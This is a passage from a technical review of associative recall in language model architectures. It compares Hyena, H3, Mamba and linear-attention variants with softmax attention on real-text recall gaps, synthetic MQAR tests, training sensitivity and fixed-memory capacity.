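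The plain long convolution was by far the worst model at recall, but recall accounts for only 40% to 44% of its gap because, without gating, it was also much worse on all the other tokens.

AR hits account for just 40.3% of the gap between the 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena and the Transformer of the same size, and the 82% average leaves this Hyena out. Its perplexity was 3.43 on AR hits, against 1.91 for the Transformer, and 11.01 on other tokens, against 9.86. The claim that the architectures perform almost equally outside recall therefore does not hold for the larger pair.

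Arora and colleagues emphasized a different comparison, in which their 70-million-parameter Transformer had a perplexity of 2.41 on AR hits, a full point better than a Hyena model 20 times its size trained on five times as much text. This comparison is inexact because the two figures probably come from different sets of tokens. The published perplexities are consistent only if AR hits were about 11% of the tokens in the large models' test and about 7% in the small models' test. The large Transformer's lead over the large Hyena doesn't have this problem.

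### Weaknesses of the measurement

The rule only counts exact repeats of token pairs. Arora and colleagues give the example of a passage whose writer can't afford an iPhone, buys an Android phone and says it was much cheaper. Predicting "cheaper" requires the earlier text, but no pair repeats, so the rule puts the token in the "other" group. This makes the measured share too low if the weaker models are also worse at this looser kind of recall. The share could also be too high, because a model can sometimes guess the second half of a repeated pair from grammar or topic alone.

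The cut-off of 1,250 occurrences is arbitrary, and it strongly affects how many tokens count as recall. When Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the rule to a large part of the Pile, 43.7% of tokens completed a repeated pair but only 4.3% passed the frequency test. A higher cut-off would label many more tokens as recall but add little to the measured gap, since the architectures hardly differ on frequent pairs.

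The cap lowers the average of the nine shares, which would be between 85% and 90% without it. The headline figure is still inflated, because it gives each model equal weight, however small its gap. The models with shares of 100% trail the Transformer by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats, so a small change in the gap changes their share a lot. If the gaps of all nine models are added together, recall accounts for roughly 70% to 75% of the total.

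The 98.2% share that Arora and colleagues give for Hyena at 358 million parameters also doesn't follow from the perplexities beside it. The formula yields about 72%, even if AR hits are 7% of tokens. The finding that recall was the largest single weakness of gated convolutions at these sizes still holds, but "about three quarters" is a safer summary than 82%.

### The 2026 repetition

Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the measurement on four kinds of linear attention:

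- Gated linear attention (GLA) has a separate forget gate for each row of its memory.
- DeltaNet uses the delta rule with no forget gate.
- Gated DeltaNet adds a single forget gate to the delta rule in each head.
- Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Kimi Linear models, combines the delta rule with a gate for each row.

They put each of these, and softmax attention, in the same surrounding network. The models had about 340 million parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Each fixed-state layer kept 131,072 numbers as its memory.

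Only 1.7% of the 16 million held-out tokens were AR hits. On these tokens, the fixed-state models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than that of softmax attention, while on the rest the difference was between −0.02 and +0.04. The last two columns below come from applying the same formula to these rounded figures. Lindqvist and Orvieto did not publish them.

| Design | Extra loss on AR hits (nats) | Extra loss on other tokens (nats) | Total gap (nats) | Share due to AR hits |
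|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | +0.18 | +0.04 | 0.042 | 7% |
| GLA | +0.22 | +0.02 | 0.023 | 16% |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.14 | +0.01 | 0.012 | 20% |
| KDA | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.018 | no gap |

Rounding matters most for Gated DeltaNet, where AR hits could account for anywhere from about 14% to 33% of the gap. KDA has no gap to explain, because its average loss is slightly lower than that of softmax attention. For every other design, AR hits account for less than half of the gap, even with generous rounding.

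Lindqvist and Orvieto traced much of the difference between 6.4% and their own 1.7% to the corpus and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Replacing their Llama 2 tokenizer with the GPT-2 tokenizer, which Arora and colleagues used, raises the rate on FineWeb-Edu to 2.4%. On the part of the Pile that is free of copyright restrictions, the rate is 3.8% with the Llama 2 tokenizer and 4.3% with GPT-2's. This subset lacks about a quarter of the original Pile, including its books and subtitles, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

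Arora and colleagues found that repeated pairs were common in scientific papers, code and question-and-answer sites, which often reuse technical terms, commands and variable names. These pairs were less common in books, Wikipedia and general web pages. The share of the gap due to recall therefore depends on the corpus as well as the architecture.

Even so, the frequency of AR hits can't explain the whole change. If AR hits made up 6.4% of tokens and the gaps per token stayed as Lindqvist and Orvieto measured them, the shares would be about 24% for DeltaNet, 43% for GLA and 49% for Gated DeltaNet. The rest of the change comes from better recall in the newer designs. Hyena's gap was 0.84 nats per AR hit at 158 million parameters and 0.66 at 358 million, several times that of any of the 2026 models. The two studies used different text and training, so this comparison is rough.

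These results support one half of the original claim and weaken the other. Linear attention is disproportionately bad at recall, since GLA's extra loss is 11 times as large on AR hits as on other tokens. But AR hits are so few that this deficit adds only 0.002 to 0.004 nats to the average loss. A difference of 0.04 nats on all other tokens, such as DeltaNet's, adds ten times as much.

### Why distant, exact matches are the hardest

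Most AR hits are easy because the earlier pair is close by. In the study by Lindqvist and Orvieto, 83% of AR hits repeated a pair from fewer than 512 tokens back. The other 17% accounted for 43% to 49% of the extra loss on AR hits, depending on the architecture.

To see whether distance alone was responsible, they also followed rare tokens from their first mention to their second. They separated cases where the same token came just before both mentions from cases where the preceding token was new. A repeated preceding token gives the model an exact cue, as "Maison" does for "Bergey".

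| Token to predict | Distance to earlier mention | Loss of softmax attention (nats) | Extra loss of fixed-state models (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR hit | 1–511 tokens | 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| AR hit | 512 or more | 1.45 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Rare token, new preceding token | 1–511 tokens | 4.03 | −0.11 to 0.14 |
| Rare token, new preceding token | 512 or more | 5.36 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Rare token, same preceding token | 1–511 tokens | 1.79 | 0.13 to 0.24 |
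| Rare token, same preceding token | 512 or more | 2.41 | 0.52 to 0.85 |

The gap is largest when the earlier mention is far away and the cue is exact. Both conditions favour softmax attention because it keeps every earlier pair and can retrieve one at any distance if the query matches its key, as it does when the cue is exact.

In a fixed-state model, every token in between updates the same matrix. Each update adds some interference or, under the delta rule, erases part of what overlaps with the token's key. A forget gate also weakens the old pair with every new token. The forget gate can't be the whole cause, because DeltaNet doesn't have one and still lost 0.46 nats on distant AR hits, more than KDA, which does.

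The gap nearly closes without the exact cue because softmax attention then gains little from its better memory of the context. At a distant second mention with a new preceding token, softmax attention's loss is 5.36 nats, not far below the 5.79 nats at a rare token's first mention.

Fixed-state models do use exact cues at a distance. KDA's loss on distant rare tokens is about 5.4 nats when the preceding token is new and 2.9 when it is the same as before. KDA recovers most of the benefit that softmax attention gets. The figures for distant matches rest on only about 3,200 tokens, so small differences between designs mean little, but the pattern holds for all four designs.

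One of the Pile passages that Arora and colleagues examined describes a computer game called SubSpace. Both Hyena and the Transformer completed the name correctly when it returned after a short gap, but only the Transformer did when it returned after more than 1,000 tokens.

### Extraction and question answering

Benchmarks measure whether these differences in loss change a model's answers. Lindqvist and Orvieto used a standard set of six, in which the model has to find information in a document it is given. Two of them test extraction. In SWDE, the model has to find an attribute in a web page, such as a film's director, and in FDA it has to find one in a regulatory document, such as the substance a medical test measures. The other four, SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and DROP, test question answering, with each question rephrased as an unfinished statement, such as "The singer who played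 the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was".

With these original prompts, softmax attention averaged 52.1% accuracy on extraction, against 21.0% for KDA, the best of the fixed-state models. On question answering, the two scored about the same, at 29.3% and 30.2%, so a study that used only question answering would have missed the recall problem.

Lindqvist and Orvieto suspected that the wording of the prompts made the difference. In extraction, the prompt ends with a label such as "Director:", which usually comes right before the answer in the document too. A question seldom matches the document's wording so closely. They therefore replaced each prompt with the four words just before the answer's first appearance in the document. For the Goblin King question, the prompt became "Goblin King (played by".

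The table gives the accuracy of softmax attention and KDA with both kinds of prompt, ordered by the typical length of the text.

| Benchmark | Length (tokens) | Softmax, original prompt | KDA, original prompt | Softmax, exact prefix | KDA, exact prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 28.4% | 34.8% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| DROP | 309 | 19.1% | 21.6% | 67.7% | 57.1% |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 50.2% | 49.6% | 84.0% | 70.3% |
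| SWDE (extraction) | 1,302 | 53.7% | 29.4% | 65.8% | 36.7% |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 19.4% | 14.8% | 48.9% | 18.8% |
| FDA (extraction) | 2,271 | 50.5% | 12.6% | 69.5% | 14.3% |

The exact prefix raised both models' accuracy on every benchmark and turned a tie on question answering into a clear lead for softmax attention. The lead grows with document length, from about 10 points on SQuAD to 14 on TriviaQA, 29 on SWDE and 55 on FDA. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences between the documents, but the order matches what the loss measurements predict.

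On Natural Questions, where the documents are long, softmax attention leads by under 5 points with the original prompt, which has no exact match in the document. The lead is 30 points when the prompt repeats the exact prefix from the document. Much of the apparent difference between extraction and question answering therefore comes from the length of the documents and how closely the prompt repeats their wording.

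High accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model retrieved the answer from the document, since it may have learned in training who played the Goblin King. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested for retrieval by replacing every occurrence of the answer with random words of about the same length, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie". They counted a response as correct only if it gave the replacement.

On the 1,190 TriviaQA examples that suited this test, softmax attention gave the replacement answer 16.4% of the time with the original prompt and 73.8% with the exact prefix. KDA went from 14.4% to 60.3%. Softmax attention's lead grew from 2 points to 13.5. With the original prompt, each model still gave the real answer about as often as it did with no document. Much of their ordinary TriviaQA score thus comes from knowledge stored in the weights, which hides differences in recall.

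The same test gave larger differences on longer documents. With the exact prefix, softmax attention produced the replacement 40.1% of the time on Natural Questions and 71.2% on FDA, while KDA produced it 12.1% and 6.7% of the time. Given only the prefix, without the document, neither model got more than 7.2% right, so the prefix doesn't reveal the answer.

These prompts isolate recall well but don't resemble normal use, since someone asking a question wouldn't normally know the four words before its answer. The original prompts are a better guide to ordinary questions about short passages, and KDA did no worse on them. The models were also small and often wrong. A larger model might turn questions into good queries more reliably, and the gap could then appear even with the original prompts.

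### Earlier and larger models

In *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits*, Arora, Eyuboglu and Rudra (2024) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, averaging results on three extraction benchmarks, FDA, SWDE and Natural Questions. Mamba and Based, a linear attention model, both trailed the Transformer, and the gap was wider on longer documents. On documents of about 1,000 tokens, Mamba trailed by 42% and Based by 27%. On documents of about 2,000 tokens, Mamba trailed by 55% and Based by 41%.

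In *Switching Linear Attention*, Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap to softmax attention, and in several settings surpassed it, in tests of recall, of learning artificial languages from context and of ordinary language modelling. Their design divides the memory into several matrices. For each entry of its output, the layer chooses among them based on the input and on how well each matrix predicted the new value. All the fixed-state models in the comparison had the same state size.

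All of these models are small by current standards, and evidence from larger ones is less direct. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, compared two open models with 7 billion parameters, RWKV-Raven and Llama 2. They didn't know how often each word pair had occurred in the models' training data, so they couldn't identify AR hits. Instead, they made random pairs from the tokens of Pile texts and placed each pair twice in a sequence of 1,024 tokens. As the number of pairs rose from 16 to 256, RWKV became steadily worse at completing them, while Llama 2 stayed level. Differences in training data could account for some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why only RWKV got worse as the number of pairs rose.

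In June 2026, Li and Merrill compared two more closely matched models in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*. Olmo 3, a Transformer, and Olmo Hybrid, which mixes recurrent layers with attention, are both 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, with closely matched data, tokenizers and training. Li and Merrill measured their losses at every position in prose, code and markup, in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

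The hybrid was better on most kinds of token. In prose, its average lead was 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words, such as "of" and "the". The lead shrank quickly when the token completed a sequence that had already appeared in the text, and was close to zero for long repeats of up to 16 tokens. It was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, because to close a bracket the model only has to find the opening one earlier in the text.

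The hybrid's attention layers can do the copying, so this comparison can't show how a model without attention would do. Li and Merrill therefore also compared a Transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network, each with about a billion parameters. On tokens that a model could copy from earlier text, both models with attention beat the recurrent one. On tokens where hybrids usually do well and copying doesn't help, the differences between architectures were sharper than in the average loss.

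Some kinds of retrieval may favour recurrent layers. In one of Li and Merrill's tests at 7 billion parameters, the text gives two people or things different attributes and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and the model must then identify which of them has a given attribute. In another, the text introduces two people with different roles, and the model must later supply the pronoun that fits one of the roles. The hybrid did better than the Transformer on both tests, while the Transformer was better at closing brackets and tags over the same distances. The first two tests also require the model to remember something from far back, so distance alone doesn't determine which architecture does better. The Transformer was better at finding a particular earlier token, which is the same skill that AR hits and exact-prefix prompts measure.

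## Synthetic recall tests: why the early ones did not separate architectures

Researchers can isolate and test a model's ability to find a particular earlier token by generating sequences from random pairs, which small models can learn in minutes or hours. The H3, Hyena and Mamba papers, published in 2022 and 2023, all included tests of this kind that their own models passed. But H3 and Hyena turned out to be much worse than Transformers on AR hits in real text.

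### The tests behind H3, Hyena and Mamba

Fu and colleagues gave two-layer models strings such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a, where the correct answer is 2. Each string had 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10, with a single query at the end. They also ran an "induction head" test with 30-token strings from a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appeared twice in each string, and the model had to recall the token that followed its first appearance.

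"Hungry Hungry Hippos" compared H3 with attention and two earlier SSMs, S4D and Gated State Spaces. The last column of the table gives the perplexity of larger models (about 125 million parameters) on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Recall test | Induction test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 5.0% | – |
| S4D | 86.0% | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 78.0% | 6.8% | 24.0 |
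| H3 | 99.8% | 100% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

A guessing score of 25% implies four possible values, which leaves at most six tokens as keys. A string of 20 tokens fits nine pairs before the query, so some pairs must appear more than once.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) used much longer strings, from about 1,000 to 131,000 tokens, but only slightly larger vocabularies, from 10 to 40. With a vocabulary of 30, a two-layer Hyena scored 100% at 30,000 and 64,000 tokens and 97.2% at 131,000. RWKV scored 12.4% at 30,000 tokens and 2.3% at 131,000, where H3 scored 0.6%. A Transformer scored 32.4% at 30,000 tokens and 26.7% at 64,000, and ran out of memory at 131,000.

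The Transformer scored low because the training set had only 2,000 strings. Poli and colleagues noted that Transformers solve the task easily on shorter strings, and can solve it at these lengths if they see enough examples and the strings fit in memory.

The length of the strings also made the test easier than it sounds. A string of 131,000 tokens holds about 65,000 pairs, while a vocabulary of 30 allows fewer than 30 keys. Each key therefore appears more than 2,000 times on average, always with the same value, and the latest copy is typically fewer than 60 tokens back.

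*Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, used an induction test with a vocabulary of 16. Two-layer models trained on sequences of 256 tokens and then faced sequences of up to 1,048,576. Mamba answered perfectly at every length, and no other model coped with more than twice the training length, although memory limits kept the attention models from going beyond 16,384 tokens. Mamba also had half the width of its rivals, at 64 against 128. (A model's width is the number of entries in the vector that represents each token.)

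This test requires a model to remember one relevant token and ignore everything after it. The model has to remember the same amount whether the sequence is 256 tokens long or a million, so a perfect score shows that Mamba can protect its memory from later input. The test does not measure how many pairs the memory can hold.

Another test in the same paper, selective copying, did separate the architectures. A model must reproduce tokens that appear at irregular intervals, so it can't rely on a fixed distance. Mamba scored 99.8%, H3 57.0% and Hyena 30.1%. When the researchers put Mamba's input-dependent SSM inside H3's design, the score rose to 99.7%, which suggests that H3 failed because its filters are fixed.

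### What designers inferred from a pass

Fu and colleagues concluded from the older SSMs' failures that these models could not remember the token that follows a particular event or compare tokens across the sequence. H3 could do both, passed the tests and came within 0.4 points of a Transformer's perplexity on web text, while the older SSMs trailed by at least 3.4 points. Fu and colleagues took this as confirmation that better results on synthetic tasks carry over to natural language.

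Their own figures only loosely support this. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both synthetic tests but had worse perplexity. H3 scored almost perfectly on the tests, so they could not explain its remaining perplexity deficit of 0.4 points.

Poli and colleagues argued that Hyena's results undermined the view that only Transformers can do difficult in-context learning. They reported that models ranked in the same order on their synthetic tests as on the Pile, where Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 and a Transformer of equal size reached 9.1.

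That near-tie depended on the Transformer chosen for comparison. Arora and colleagues used a stronger one based on Llama, and at about 360 million parameters Hyena trailed it, 10.07 to 9.44. The two studies differ in other ways, but the weaker baseline probably helped hide the recall problem.

*Mamba* described its induction test as "surprisingly predictive of the in-context learning ability" of language models. Like the other tests, it relied on the assumption that a model that passes a small test has a method that also works at full scale. This assumption fails if the model can pass the small test with a shortcut.

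### How a model can pass with one channel per key

Arora and colleagues made three criticisms of the earlier tests:

- Each sequence had one query, whereas a page of real text may call for many lookups.
- The query always came at the same position.
- The vocabulary had at most 40 tokens, fewer than the model's width, while language models usually have 30,000 to 50,000.

Poli and colleagues had anticipated part of the third point. They wrote that a vocabulary of 10 shows only whether a model is structurally capable of recall and that larger vocabularies expose further gaps, but they tested vocabularies only up to 40.

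When the vocabulary is small, a model can reserve part of its memory for every possible key. Fu and colleagues used this approach to prove that H3 can solve the recall task. Their construction uses four keys, a to d, and four values, 1 to 4. The model has a width of 8, divided into four heads of two channels each, with one head for each key. The two channels store the key's value in binary, with 1 as 00, 2 as 01, 3 as 10 and 4 as 11.

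The layer then works in three steps:

1. At each token, every head receives the token's binary code but admits it only if the previous token was that head's key.
2. The head adds the admitted code to its running total, which never fades.
3. The head outputs its total only if the current token is its key.

In the string a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a, the token 2 follows a, so head a stores 01. Head c then stores 11 at 4, head b stores 10 at 3, and head d stores 00 at 1. When a returns, only head a produces an output, 01, which the last layer decodes as 2. If the pair "a 2" had appeared three times, the total would be 03, a multiple of the same code, and the answer would still be 2. The repeated pairs in a small-vocabulary test therefore don't change the answer.

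The method needs one head per possible key, with enough channels in each head to write out a value. Four keys with two-bit values need 8 channels, which fits within the width of 32 used in the H3 test. If half of the 30 tokens in the Hyena test were keys and half were values, the method would need 15 × 4 = 60 channels, just under the models' width of 64. With 4,096 keys and 4,096 values, it would need 4,096 × 12 = 49,152 channels.

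The waste comes from reserving space for every key that might appear. In a text with 32 pairs, 4,064 of the 4,096 heads would stay empty. A model of ordinary width must give the keys overlapping codes and compare the query with the keys that did appear. Softmax attention makes this comparison directly, while in a fixed-state model the overlapping codes interfere.

This construction proves that a shortcut exists, although the trained H3 may have found another solution. It also suggests that the small vocabulary is the most serious of the three criticisms. Head a responds whenever a appears, so the method would answer any number of queries at any positions, and only a larger vocabulary would make it fail.

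### Multi-query associative recall

Arora and colleagues designed MQAR to remove all three weaknesses. The input is a sequence of tokens x_0, x_1, .... For every token x_i that also appeared at an earlier position j, the model must output x_{j+1}, the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

In their example, the sequence begins with five pairs and then repeats the keys in a new order:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

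The answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. If each question mark takes up one position, A reappears after 10 positions; C, F and E reappear after 8; and B reappears after 16. A model must look back over three different distances in one sequence, and the distances change from one sequence to the next.

To generate the data, Arora and colleagues split a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens into 4,096 keys and 4,096 values. They matched keys to values at random for each sequence, so a model couldn't memorise the pairs in training. They placed the chosen pairs at the start, repeated each key once at a random later position, and put filler everywhere else. Short distances between a pair and its repeated key were more likely than long ones, as in real text, where most repeated pairs recur within 100 tokens.

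A model that guesses among the values is right about once in 4,000 tries, compared with once in four in the H3 test, so partial success is easy to detect.

Each model had two layers and trained on 100,000 sequences. Attention with a width of 64 solved the task perfectly at every length tested, from 64 to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions (H3, Hyena, RWKV and a simplified layer called BaseConv) needed a width at least equal to the sequence length to exceed 90% accuracy, which at 512 tokens is eight times the width attention needed. This requirement is approximate because the test covered only four lengths and four widths, each double the last.

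Longer sequences contain more possible distances between matching tokens, and a convolution's fixed filter must cover them all. Arora and colleagues tested this by making BaseConv's filters depend on the input. A program compared the tokens and placed a spike in the filter at the distance of each match. BaseConv then needed almost the same width at every sequence length.

Other architectures failed for different reasons. Arora and colleagues kept the sequence length at 256 tokens and raised the number of pairs from 8 to 64. RetNet, a recurrent model similar to linear attention with a constant forget gate, needed more width as the number of pairs grew. Attention restricted to the last 32 tokens worked with up to 16 pairs, which fill exactly 32 tokens, and did worse with more. A window of 8 tokens failed in every setting.

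MQAR reproduced in small models the deficit that gated convolutions had on AR hits in real text. But it differed from the earlier tests in the number of queries, their positions and the vocabulary size all at once, so the results didn't show which difference was responsible.

### Which change mattered?

Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, went back to a single query but kept the large vocabulary. (Aryaman Arora is not Simran Arora, the first author of *Zoology*.) Each sequence had 32 pairs, drawn from a total of 8,192 keys and values, followed by a divider and one query. They trained two-layer models of five widths on about 100,000 sequences, with a range of training settings for each.

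The table gives the average probability that the best model of each kind assigned to the correct answer.

| Model | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Based | 21.8% | 92.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Mamba | 6.5% | 74.4% | 79.4% | 88.7% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 1.1% | 66.7% | 85.3% | 55.5% | 84.8% |
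| Hyena | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 12.7% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 0.0% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| H3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Accuracy, the share of cases where the model's first choice is correct, was slightly higher, reaching 91.25% for Mamba and 99.06% for Based.

H3's drop in accuracy is the most informative result. It scored 99.8% on the 2022 test but never reached 2% on this one, although both have a single query at the end. A test can therefore expose the weakness without using several queries or varying their positions. Even with a single final query, the distance to the matching pair can vary, because the pair can be anywhere in the list.

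The larger vocabulary is the most likely cause, but the newer test also gave models more pairs to remember. A vocabulary of 10 can't supply 32 different keys, so the H3 test had at most six distinct pairs, while the newer test had 32. A small vocabulary lets a model reserve a channel for each key and also limits how much it has to store, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

Theory suggests that vocabulary size separately affects recall. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) concludes that a Mamba model's state size and width must both grow with the vocabulary for the model to recall reliably.

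Studies that use the name MQAR still choose different vocabulary sizes. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) describes its version, with sequences of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 256, as considerably harder than usual. Its new design exceeded 95% accuracy at a width of 256. But the vocabulary is then no larger than the model's width, which is the condition that Simran Arora and colleagues had criticised, and the longer sequences don't make room for more keys. This score isn't comparable with one from a test with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

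Many queries per sequence do help in training, because they provide more feedback. Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained only on the answer to the final query, so each sequence supplied one training signal, whereas an MQAR sequence with 64 queries supplies 64. Some of the weaker models in the table might therefore have done better with more training. DeltaNet's scores are a clear sign that training was a problem, since it did much worse at a width of 128 than at 64, even though its memory was larger at 128.

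### The learning-rate objection

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, argued that earlier comparisons had often trained recurrent models at the wrong learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. If it is too low, the model may not learn the task in the time allowed, and if it is too high, training can become unstable.

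They did more than 3,000 training runs, which took about 20,000 GPU hours. Like Simran Arora and colleagues, they used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Their settings ranged in difficulty from 4 pairs in 64 tokens to 64 pairs in 512 tokens.

Attention did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates but jumped to near their best in a narrow band. The original MQAR study tried only four rates, roughly 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.01. Each is about 4.6 times the one before, so a band narrower than that could lie entirely between two of them. The H3 and Hyena tests of 2022 and 2023 used a single rate, 0.0005, so some of the failures of other models in those tests may also have come from poor tuning.

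With a finer search, two-layer Mamba models solved MQAR at widths far below the length of the sequence. One layer was enough in some settings. With 16 pairs in 256 tokens, a one-layer Mamba succeeded at a width of 64, the smallest tested. Width understates Mamba's memory, because at its usual settings each layer keeps 32 numbers for every unit of width. This one-layer model therefore has 2,048 numbers to store the 16 pairs.

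Some architectures still performed poorly after tuning. A one-layer Hyena needed a width of 1,024, four times the sequence length, for the same task, and two-layer Hyena models still trailed attention at small widths. In one set of one-layer runs, Mamba reached 99% accuracy, while Hyena reached 30%, H3 24% and RWKV 19%.

Okpekpe and Orvieto concluded that Transformers and SSMs differ much more in how easily they learn than in what they can represent. Their results support this for Mamba, but the original finding still holds for Hyena, a gated convolution that needs far more width than attention even after careful tuning.

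The number of layers also affects the ranking. One-layer attention scored about 2% in these tests at every width tested, up to 2,048, because an induction head needs a second layer. Mamba would therefore rank far above attention in a one-layer comparison but not in a two-layer one.

Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same sensitivity in a copying task, where a model must reproduce a whole string. The table gives the accuracy of models of different shapes.

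| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

Doubling Mamba's depth to match the Transformer's parameter count barely helped, while adding width solved the task. A comparison at equal size can therefore show Mamba failing or solving the task, depending on whether the extra parameters go into depth or width.

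They suspect that forgetting makes learning difficult. For a model to learn that a value matters, the training signal must travel back from the query to the original pair, and a forget gate weakens that signal at every step. DeltaNet, which has no such gate, was as robust to the learning rate as a Transformer in their one-layer tests, while Mamba-2 was only slightly more stable than Mamba. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since DeltaNet also differs from the others in other ways. Its uneven scores in the tests by Aryaman Arora and colleagues also suggest that its training isn't always reliable.

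The random seed can affect results as much as the learning rate. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) trained the same small model five times on MQAR with 32 pairs, changing only the seed. Each run either learned the task almost perfectly or stayed near chance. The mean accuracy was 60.9%, about what three successes and two failures would give. A new rule for how quickly the memory decays raised the mean to 99.6%, with almost no variation.

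Many studies report only the best run, which shows what a model can learn but not how often it learns it. The frequency also matters for language modelling, because a laboratory that trains one large model can't afford to repeat the run until recall appears.

### Modern designs pass when memory is ample

Fixed-state designs that came after the gated convolutions generally pass these tests if their memory is large enough for the number of pairs. Lee and colleagues made the task harder by letting the same key have different values in different contexts. Each sequence had four blocks of 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192. Each block began with a context token, which appeared again before a group of queries to indicate which block to use. The model had to store 128 associations and remember which context was active.

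Every recurrent model solved this test, or nearly did, with one layer and a large enough state. A version of Lee and colleagues' design needed the smallest state, 4,096 numbers, or 32 per association. The Transformer needed two layers.

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested linear-attention models with much less memory. The state size was 1,024 and the tests used up to 64 pairs, which left as few as 16 numbers per pair. Softmax attention solved the task in every setting. The linear-attention designs ended up retrieving similar numbers of pairs but learned at different speeds, so a study that stopped training early would have found larger differences between them.

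Every fixed-size memory fails when it has to store enough pairs, and newer studies increase the number of pairs until it does. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) tested two versions of a linear-attention layer at a width of 128. The better version recalled 99.9% of 256 pairs and 57.2% of 1,024. The other version had a memory about four times as large but did worse at every number of pairs, recalling 33.5% at the highest. Memory size alone therefore doesn't determine the score.

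A test can also include more pairs than the model saw in training. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences of 512 tokens with up to 128 pairs, then tested them on as many as 1,024 pairs in 4,096 tokens. GLA averaged 71.5% over the four test lengths at the largest state size. A low score on such a test could come from limited memory capacity or from difficulty with unfamiliar lengths.

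The ranking of two models can change with the kind of memory a test requires. *Naju* (2026), which introduced an SSM of that name, compared it with Mamba-2 on MQAR, on retention of scattered items over long distances, and on a task where new values overwrite old ones. The ranking changed from task to task. Naju's MQAR score also fell at large widths, but it improved after a change that left the architecture the same, so the fall came mainly from training rather than a lack of memory.

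Passing MQAR doesn't guarantee good recall in a language model either. Lee and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text and tested them on the six extraction and question-answering benchmarks. Their Transformer averaged 28.3%, and one with an improved form of attention averaged 33.7%. The best fixed-state model averaged 20.6% and DeltaNet 17.3%. On FDA, one of the extraction benchmarks, the Transformer scored 29.5% and DeltaNet 5.4%.

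One likely reason is that ordinary training rarely rewards recall. Few tokens in ordinary text are associative recall (AR) hits, whereas every answer that counts toward the loss in a synthetic test is a lookup.

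## Theory and capacity measurements: how much a fixed-size memory can hold

A fixed-state model may recall poorly because it has had too little training on recall or because its state is too small. Proofs establish the minimum memory size needed to recall a given number of key-value pairs, and measurements show how far trained models are from that minimum.

### Interference in a small memory

Linear attention stores each pair by adding the product of its key and value to one matrix. Take the pairs A 4, B 3 and C 6, and give every key and value a vector of two numbers with length one:

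| Pair | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C 6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so C's key must overlap with the others. Its dot product is 0.6 with A's key and 0.8 with B's. The three products sum to a matrix of four numbers, with rows (0.64, 0.48) and (−0.48, 1.64).

To answer a query, the model multiplies the matrix by the key and picks the value whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

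| Query | Output | Score for 4 | Score for 3 | Score for 6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 | 4 |
| B | (−0.48, 1.64) | −0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 3 |
| C | (0, 1.60) | 0 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 3 (wrong) |

The output for C is the vector for 6, plus 0.6 times the vector for 4 and 0.8 times the vector for 3. The two extra terms bring the result closer to 3 than to 6, so the model answers wrongly even though it stored the pair.

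Softmax attention, with the same overlaps multiplied by ten as its scores, gives C's own pair a weight of 0.87 and correctly answers 6. When the delta rule writes C last at full strength, the query C returns exactly the vector for 6, but the erasure also damages the overlapping pair B 3. The query B now returns (−0.96, 1.00), which is closer to 6 than to 3.

Longer value vectors also help. With three entries each, the three value vectors could be perpendicular. The query C would then score 0.6 for 4, 0.8 for 3 and 1 for 6, so the model would correctly answer 6. The matrix would have six entries instead of four. Capacity therefore depends on the length of the values as well as the keys.

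### What no fixed memory can do

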